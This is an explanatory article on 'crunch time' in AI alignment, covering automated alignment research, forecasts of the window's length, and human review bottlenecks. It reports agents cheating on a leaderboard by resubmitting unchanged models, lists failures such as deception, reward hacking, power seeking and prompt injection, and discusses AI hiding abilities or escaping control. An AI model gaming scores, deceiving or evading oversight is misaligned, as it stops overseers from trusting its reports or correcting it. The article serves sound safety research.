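# Crunch time in AI alignment: research and decisions when postponed safety work comes due

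## What is crunch time, and why would alignment work be left until then?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), crunch time is the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still control it. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems expect to do much of their safety work in that period, with AI systems doing most of the work. This safety work is mainly alignment, which means making an AI system reliably try to do what people intend, even when nobody is watching it.

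Nobody yet knows how to align a system much more capable than its makers. Developers train today's chatbots partly by asking people to rate answers and then rewarding the system for answers that rate well. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works only as far as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI (2023) concluded in *Introducing Superalignment* that people cannot reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, and that the method therefore will not work for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

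One proposed way out is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work of proposing, running and analysing experiments. AI already does some of this. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes that AI systems grade other models' outputs during training, label the inner parts of neural networks that researchers want to understand, and check models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. In the full version, they would also come up with ideas, criticise them and decide which experiments to run.

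But the same kind of labour can also make AI more capable, and that progress may speed itself up. Only some thousands of people work on the most advanced AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that AI researchers running as parallel copies could add the equivalent of millions more. Those copies would help build better successors, which would be better researchers in turn. The resulting rapid acceleration is called an intelligence explosion, and GovAI's paper suggests it could compress years of progress into months or less. The furthest stage of this process is an AI that designs its own successor with no human help, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) described as still in the future.

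### Where crunch time begins and ends

Crunch time is the period between the first AI systems that add much to alignment research and the first systems that people cannot control. Estimates of its length differ widely.

Carlsmith has a stricter version of the same idea, the "sweet spot". AI systems in the sweet spot are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem, if people can draw those abilities out, but the precautions in place leave them no way to take power from humanity. The end of crunch time therefore depends on the precautions as well as on the AI. The same model could be in the sweet spot at a company with tight monitoring and outside it at a careless one. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", where AI systems could take over and people rely on them to choose not to.

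There is no agreed test for when crunch time has begun. Models keep reaching the top scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, so people have to write harder ones. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking in technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, made this point in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She would not conclude that an AI threatened the world because it had a perfect score on every existing benchmark. She would trust a company's own observation that it was making discoveries faster than before, though she granted that this signal comes very late.

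The evaluation nonprofit METR faced this problem in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave it a private version of a company risk report and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR would say only that it was plausible those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, even more than three months after the fact and with far better access than outsiders normally get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

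Even a good test of AI research ability might not show whether AI can help with safety. Cotra describes an unlucky order of events in which AI systems become excellent at, say, making the next model learn from less data, but remain poor at everything else. The intelligence explosion would then be under way without any AI that could help with safety. She is somewhat reassured that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research. The researchers she knows who got large speedups from AI by late 2025 worked on safety.

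The end of crunch time is even harder to test for. The only conclusive proof that people cannot control an AI is that it has escaped their control, and by then the proof is of little use. Any earlier judgment has to be inferred from weaker systems and staged trials, and a system with its own aims would have a reason to hide its abilities. Carlsmith also does not assume that people will get to use the sweet spot. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the sweet spot passes before anyone can use it.

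### The case for waiting, and Byrnes's reply

Eli Tyre's post "How do we prepare for final crunch time?" (2021) took as its premise a claim then circulating among alignment researchers, that most alignment work would happen in the last few years or months before transformative AI. The reason given was that only then would researchers know what the systems looked like and be able to try ideas out on them. Tyre concluded that, if the claim was true, people in 2021 should mostly be equipping whoever would do the work at the end.

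The case for waiting has some merit. A researcher in 2015 had no good reason to expect that the leading AI systems of the next decade would write out their reasoning in English, and a fair amount of today's safety work consists of reading that reasoning. Some tasks cannot start early at all, such as checking the source code of a program that has not been written.

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used "endgame safety" to mean the safety work that people could not do, or did not do, before the last moments. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Byrnes agreed that endgame safety is important but objected to two conclusions that people draw from its importance. One is that the endgame should come sooner, so that the real work can begin. Byrnes argued that bringing it forward by some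 number of years amounts to putting every alignment researcher to sleep for those years, when they could have worked through them and the endgame as well.

The other conclusion is that money and people should move from safety research now to safety research later, when researchers will know more. Byrnes replied that later researchers will be better off in some ways but much worse off in others, above all in how much time they have. If they hold back their AI for long, somebody less careful will probably release one. Much of the work also can't be done ten times faster with ten times the staff. Clearing up confused concepts may take years, and persuading a whole field of a counterintuitive idea may take years more. Byrnes pointed to the slow acceptance of evolution and plate tectonics. Supporting software needs repeated rounds of building, testing and repair, and people hired quickly know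 less and need training.

Better evidence does not remove the difficulty. Researchers might be able to make a deceptive early AGI misbehave on demand and still not know how to fix it. Their fix might only teach the system to deceive more skilfully, or they might need to start again with a new design and not have time.

One commenter on the post gave a counterargument that does not depend on better knowledge. If AI does most research in the final years, what matters is the share of that AI labour that goes to alignment, and this share may fall as more companies catch up. The commenter guessed that it would be about a third with three leading developers, one of them focused on safety, but might be an eighth two years later, with five more developers who cared less. The commenter more or less admitted that these figures were invented, and the argument assumes early AI systems that are both trustworthy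 and good at alignment research. Still, it shows that Byrnes's sleeping-researchers comparison holds only if nothing else gets worse in the meantime.

Automating research weakens some parts of Byrnes's objection more than others. The point about hiring becomes much weaker, since a company can start another thousand copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon. The point about concepts depends on whether AI can do that kind of thinking quickly. The points about persuasion and less careful rivals still mostly hold, because they concern people.

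### From a prediction to a company plan

OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. The team planned to develop a way to train the AI on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help judge them. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour in the trained AI, and deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

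OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It dissolved the team less than a year later, in May 2024, after both leaders left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power.

Carlsmith gave the plan its fullest defence in March 2025, after the team had ended, on grounds rather different from those Tyre had reported. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which improves the labour. In the other, safe AI labour improves alignment and control, which lets people safely use more capable AI. If the capability loop runs on AI labour while safety research still depends on human labour, capability outpaces safety, and people lose control unless they deliberately slow AI development a great deal. On this view, alignment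 researchers need AI labour because capability researchers will have it, whatever else they may learn by waiting.

Carlsmith cites critics who reject the plan outright because they think people must solve alignment before they can safely use AI to work on it. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, went further. They held that humanity should not attempt the technical problem at its present level of ability and should first find ways to make people smarter, which would require a long halt to AI development. Carlsmith doubts that such a halt is achievable and thinks it foolish to give up the strongest available tool before seriously trying to use it. The disagreement is about whether AI systems that are not yet proven safe can do alignment work that people can check.

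By the time of Cotra's interview, the plan was close to standard. She found some form of it in the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though not all of them expected a distinct crunch time. She said the plan only makes sense if people can notice the window coming and it lasts at least six months or a year, even without a drastic slowdown in AI development. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within weeks, there would be no time to respond.

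Cotra also told the interviewer that "crunch time isn't 100% a special thing" and that nobody should wait for it before starting. It is the period when she expects many jobs that were hard to automate to become easier to automate. In the meantime, she wants organisations to keep testing which parts of their work AI can already do. She also wants people to get on with work that has a long lead time and gains little from AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics. Byrnes similarly wrote that the endgame has no sharp boundary and might already have begun.

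### How much of the research AI was doing by late 2026

By then the companies had begun to publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured how long coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence) spent working for its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was less than total human working time. By mid-August, it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

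The figure of 3.1 measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a wrong idea adds a full workday to the count. Of the tasks agents completed successfully over the previous six months that would take a human four to eight hours, more than half needed a person to step in at least once. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had also acquired much more computing power, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the agents.

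Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. As of August, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Here, "led" means that people gave high-level instructions and supervised while Claude did most of the rest.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No work reached full autonomy, but over 90% reached at least the level of collaboration. Because Claude was both studied and used as the grader, human graders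 might well have arrived at a figure other than 26%, though the rise from under 1% is probably too steep for grading error to explain all of it.

The share of the work that AI does also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude did its part instantly, and everything else continued at the old pace, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The parts that AI cannot do limit the speedup. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own figures, saying that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time and that computing power may also limit progress.

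Over 11 weeks from August to October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees to measure how much the company's AI research had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment,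 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

None of these headline figures separates alignment research from other work. METR's doubling concerns tasks with clear answers, and the conceptual work that Byrnes expected to take years has few such tasks. People could therefore accept all of these figures and still disagree about whether crunch time began in the summer of 2026 or has not started yet.

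## How long might the window last?

Whenever crunch time begins, its length depends on two quantities. The first is the gap, g, between the first AI systems useful for alignment and the first uncontrollable ones, measured in years of progress at an earlier pace, such as 2024's. The second is the speed multiplier, m, which is how many times faster than that pace AI progresses during the window. The window lasts g/m years.

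A four-year gap would shrink to 12 months if progress ran four times as fast as before, and to less than five months if it ran ten times as fast.

| Gap (g) | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 5 weeks |
| 4 years | 2 years | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 12 months |

Nobody has measured g, and four years is only an example. Better precautions would widen the gap.

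Some evidence about m comes from METR, which put it at about 2 for Anthropic in October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. For a four-year gap, that range means a window of about 16 months to three years. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, attribute a speedup of about 1.7 times to AI itself. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Labour is only one input to research, so it has to grow by more than 1.7 times to speed up research by that much.

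### What happens if m rises

These calculations assume that m stays the same throughout the window, which is unlikely if AI keeps getting better at AI research. Suppose m is 4 for the first three months, 8 for the next three and 16 after that. The first three months cover one year of the gap and the next three cover two. The last year then takes about three weeks, so the whole window lasts just under seven months instead of 12. Dividing the gap by the starting value of m therefore overestimates the window if m rises. The last three weeks are also when people would have the most capable systems they could still study safely.

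GovAI's paper on intelligence explosions has a worked example in which the AI systems themselves cause the rise. It uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much extra output comes from extra labour. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, which the paper writes as r > 1 where r = λ/β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller than β, progress gradually slows.

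GovAI sets λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, using other researchers' estimates from historical data. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current rate, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

At today's rate of software progress, the four-year gap spans between ten and eleven doublings. Under this feedback, those doublings would take about 18 months, or about four and a half months if m were already 4 when the feedback began.

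These figures are uncertain. The historical estimates cover three subfields of AI research, and for two of them the plausible range of r includes values below 1. The estimates also cover years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from better or more plentiful chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, so the true r could be higher.

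The λ value of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by about 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same lengthens GovAI's 17 months to about 23.

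### What drives the speed multiplier

The biggest acceleration would come from the number of AI researchers a company could run. GovAI estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

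Better algorithms would then increase that number without any new chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimated that the computing power needed to run AI at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold each year, while the computing power available was growing about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers by 25 each year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

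If labour were all that mattered, m would soon be enormous, but 20 million AI researchers would have to share roughly the same chips that a few thousand people now use for experiments. According to GovAI, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, though they already make some useful predictions from very small experiments.

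Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is fairly optimistic that researchers could work around this limit, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. But GovAI points out that, in the main analysis of the problem, better algorithms make research and training more efficient by the same proportion, so they do not remove the bottleneck by themselves.

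Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. The largest training runs can last three months or more. Ord calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. He proves that, however much each generation improves on the last, progress cannot grow towards infinity within a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero.

That result implies a minimum length for the window. If crossing the gap takes four generations and each needs a three-month training run, the window lasts at least a year. This minimum may not hold, though, because developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training shortens the run itself. Ord also warns that each new model could be a larger jump from the last. The gap might then take only one or two generations to cross, and people would have little chance to learn from the systems in between.

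In the short term, m may well keep rising. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

### Forecasts of length and forecasts of dates

People often use "timelines" for several different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates the time until AI reaches some ability, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until AI is visibly in charge. The window closes when human decisions stop mattering, which could come well before anybody notices. Forecasts of when AI will automate research or when superintelligence will arrive don't give the length of the window.

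In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, Cotra forecast a default of 12 months from the automation of AI research to vastly superhuman AI. She thought AI might make ten or more years of ordinary progress in a year or two, or even in six months. Her 12 months therefore fits a gap of about ten years of ordinary progress and a speedup, m, of about 10. If the gap is really four years, the same speedup gives less than five months, and she considers six months the minimum for the plan to make sense.

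However, she counts the 12 months from the point when AI automates nearly all AI research. AI could add a lot to alignment research before then, which would make the window longer than 12 months. She said that 12 months was not enough. She would rather spread the transition over 10 or 20 years, and prefers gradual progress to a long pause followed by a jump.

In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also forecast what would follow full automation. His median estimate was that algorithms would improve 100,000-fold to a million-fold within a year. At GovAI's rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, that much progress would normally take about six to seven and a half years, so it would easily cover a four-year gap. But Greenblatt was very uncertain. In his 25th-percentile case, progress was barely faster than before, most likely because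 the AI researchers were all waiting for the same chips.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the window would open later and last about half a year longer, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

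The group changed its mind after METR's report. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI, and it would fall within the window or near its start. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, if a software-driven explosion happens at all.

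Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He was describing systems that people would have very little chance of controlling, so their arrival would close the window. If he is right and development does not slow down, there is about a one-in-three chance that the window closes within a year. The forecast doesn't cover when the window opened, or whether it has opened yet.

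Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects the window to open later, but a late window could still be short. Its length depends on the reason for the delay. If AI research is slow to automate but speeds up sharply afterwards, the window might last only months. If a chip shortage slows everything down, it would probably lengthen the window too.

### Why calendar time matters even with unlimited AI labour

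A company could have millions of AI researchers and still run out of time, because some steps in research have to follow one another. If each experiment takes a month and its result determines what to try next, the company can run only twelve in a year and four in a window of 4.8 months. In four years at the old pace, it could have run 48.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguishes serial research, which has to happen in order, from parallel research, which many workers can do at once. Extra workers help much more with parallel research.

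Speeding up thinking doesn't shorten the time an experiment takes to run. Suppose a researcher spends one week planning an experiment and three weeks waiting for it to finish. An AI that plans instantly cuts the cycle from four weeks to three, so the researcher can complete 17 cycles a year instead of 13.

Companies can use extra computing power to avoid some of the waiting. Instead of waiting for a result, they could run the next experiment for every result they might get. But the number of experiments grows very quickly. If each experiment has ten possible outcomes, doing three steps at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments instead of three, and doing six steps at once takes 111,111. Since chips are likely to be scarce already, this would work for a few important steps at most.

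Some alignment research is less sequential. Researchers can run thousands of tests on an existing model at the same time, and many of those tests take only hours. Finding out whether a new training method produces a trustworthy model takes longer, because researchers have to train the model first. If the method fails, they have to change it and train another model.

Capabilities research also has serial steps, and GovAI gives them as one reason why its equation must eventually break down. They put safety at a particular disadvantage only if safety research has more of them or its steps are harder to shorten. One reason to expect this is that people need to understand safety results before relying on them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutional delays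 would take up some of that time too.

### When AI speeds up capabilities first

So far, the model assumes that AI becomes useful for safety at about the time it starts to speed up capabilities research. In Cotra's unlucky orderings, it becomes useful for safety much later. Suppose AI starts to speed up capabilities research when uncontrollable systems are four years of progress away, but can't help with alignment until they are one year of progress away. Then g is only 1, and if m has reached 10 by then, the window lasts about five weeks. If AI becomes uncontrollable before it becomes useful for safety, there is no window.

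Cotra's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, found this odd, because an AI that can only help the next model learn more efficiently can't take over the world and so shouldn't be very troubling in itself. Cotra answered that the danger might come at the last step. She compared such systems to AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no broad understanding of the world. Similarly narrow systems might find, almost by blind search, a new design that quickly becomes far more general.

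Abilities might arrive in this order because AI learns fastest on tasks where success is quick to check and hard to fake, such as writing code that runs. Many capabilities tasks are like this. It is much harder to train an AI to judge whether a safety plan will work a year later, or whether an argument in moral philosophy is sound. Cotra expects AI to do worse on tasks the less they resemble machine-learning research and software engineering.

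The extreme version already looks unlikely. GovAI cites work from April 2026 in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. In a milder version, which is still quite possible, AI is good at safety experiments with clear scores but poor at judging whether a new system is safe to use. Some alignment work would then speed up early, but the work needed to decide whether to go ahead would not.

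AI systems in crunch time are good at AI research by definition, so Cotra proposes directing them to build AI that is better at the missing skills. This would use up part of the window, and it would compete for AI labour that companies want for capabilities research.

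## What would alignment research look like inside the window?

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new training method makes its models less likely to lie under pressure. Somebody has to choose that question over others, design a test, run it, interpret the result and decide whether to rely on it. By late 2026, AI did much of the designing and running, while people still did most of the choosing, interpreting and deciding.

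### One research cycle

According to Anthropic's economic research, people using its coding agent, Claude Code, made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

AI was getting better at the smaller choices, though. Anthropic took 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had gone in an unproductive direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64%. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice was poor, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

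AI is strongest when somebody has already set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Agents also do much of the troubleshooting. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

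Longer tasks still took up people's time. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human help. At that rate, a researcher whose agents successfully complete eight such tasks in a day can expect to help with more than four of them, and also has to notice any other tasks that failed.

Interpreting results may get harder as people do less of the work themselves. Anthropic thinks its staff are still better than Claude at judging which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. But one employee described days when everything breaks for no obvious reason and they realize they have lost track of their own work. People at OpenAI also still decided whether to rely on a result by scaling up, pausing or releasing a system.

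### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI could do the middle of this cycle on alignment problems. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure:

- deception: saying something the model privately knows to be false
- sycophancy: giving up a true answer because the user disagrees
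- jailbreaks: obeying a harmful request because of how the user disguises it
- prompt injection: following instructions hidden in a document or tool output
- power seeking: taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage
- hallucination: making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias: letting a person's demographic group shape the text
- privacy violation: revealing personal information where it doesn't belong
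- reward hacking: exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty: answering confidently without knowing

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The scores went onto a leaderboard, and other agents could copy and improve the best methods. The rules barred agents from using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model, and a second Claude read their code before it ran.

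The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark had closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the evaluator combined their shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes a root. A method that made no progress on just one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

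A method can fit the quirks of its benchmarks without fixing the underlying behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, and for all ten failures the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped on almost every failure when an AI auditor invented new scenarios and questioned the model over several turns. Methods that trained against only one benchmark did not generalise in this way. According to Anthropic's summary, the share of the gap closed ranged from 26% to 96%, depending on the failure.

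For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Starting agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

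The comparison favored the agents. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and six researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods that agents find.

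The fixes may also have made the models worse at following detailed instructions. The longer version of the study on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that this ability fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could only reliably catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

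A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from any of these 39 attempts, though nobody knows how many other cheating attempts the monitor missed.

The part closest to the plan for crunch time had a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result is impressive, but the 65% comes from the same audit on which Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score.

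An earlier Anthropic study gives a reason for caution. In April 2026, nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But The Decoder reported that the best method closed 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks and only 47% on coding tasks, and the result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

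### Questions with no trusted score

The agents in these studies could try hundreds of methods because they had a score that showed which ones worked. In an April 2025 essay, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they mainly check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they judge whether an experiment was informative and whether a hypothesis fits the data, and further experiments can correct those judgments. In conceptual research, no experiment or formal proof can settle the question when people need an answer, so they can only think and argue. Philosophy and forecasting the distant future are examples, and experts in both still disagree about basic questions.

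Alignment research includes all of these. Reducing sycophancy on a benchmark means making a number go up, but deciding whether the benchmark captures the kind of sycophancy that would matter in a much more capable model is conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and that it will be hard to automate for the same reason as conceptual work. If the measure is poor, agents that are very good at raising the score could leave the company with a less aligned system than its researchers would have produced by following their best guess.

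In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a related argument about the last step of the cycle. They work mostly for the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they assume that the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anybody. They are concerned about the overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. Like any judgment about whether people can still control an AI, this estimate has to rest on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

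Training on human approval makes the problem worse. If reviewers reward work that looks right to them, the remaining errors will mostly be ones they don't notice. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the filename of a test for scheming, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

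Adding up the evidence is hard too, even when each piece is sound. Suppose ten papers all suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion, but if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, it could be one in ten. Copies of one model, trained on the same data, are quite likely to share assumptions.

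Human researchers make these mistakes as well. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. They could correct the error because it did little harm in the meantime, but a company that wrongly concludes its next system is safe may not get the chance to correct its mistake.

Carlsmith is more hopeful than this might suggest, because much alignment research is empirical and AI could do a great deal of it quickly. Some of that work could test which ways of checking conceptual research are reliable. Chen and colleagues' results support the first part of this plan but don't test the second, because people had already chosen and validated every benchmark in their study.

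### The review bottleneck

Even people who could judge every result well might not have the time. Anthropic expects human review to hold back AI development if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. A team that checked ten methods a day would need about 160 working days, more than seven months, to get through the 1,601 attempts in Chen and colleagues' study. The team could concentrate on the few at the top of the leaderboard, but reviewers can't do this for research that has no trusted score.

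Results can pile up even when the team is fast enough on average. If a team can check 10 results a day, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from a result's arrival to the end of its check as

1 / (10 − arrivals per day) days

| Arrivals per day | Average time in the system | Average number of results in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
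| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |

Going from 9 results a day to 9.9 is only a 10% increase, but it makes the delay ten times longer, because results arrive unevenly and a team that is nearly always busy has almost no slack to catch up after a bad day. Above 10 results a day, the team never catches up. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by two results every day.

A ten-day delay would matter in a short window. The 4.8-month window in the earlier example had room for four month-long experiments in a row, but there is only time for three if each result needs ten days of waiting and checking before the next experiment can start.

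The model assumes that results arrive independently at a steady average rate, that checking times vary randomly, with many short checks and a few very long ones, and that the team takes one result at a time and never gives up on any. If every check took the same time, the ten-day delay would fall to about five days. If hundreds of agents finished overnight and delivered their results together, the delay would be longer. The ten days is also a long-run average. At 9.9 arrivals a day, a queue that starts empty would take years to reach it, so the delay in a window of a few months would be shorter. A sensible team would also check the most important results first.

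The same formula shows why reviewers would be tempted to hurry. If the team that receives 9.9 results a day spends one-sixth less time on each, it can check 12 a day, and the average delay falls from ten days to about half a day. The company sees the shorter delay at once, but any errors that the quicker checks miss may not show up for months.

### Do hurried reviewers trust automated advice too much?

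Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the resulting errors into following bad advice and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. Someone reviewing AI research with an AI-written summary on the screen could make either error.

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of this research, much of it on aviation and process control. They concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. A reviewer with 99 results in the queue is in a similar position, even before accounting for the effect of stress on judgment.

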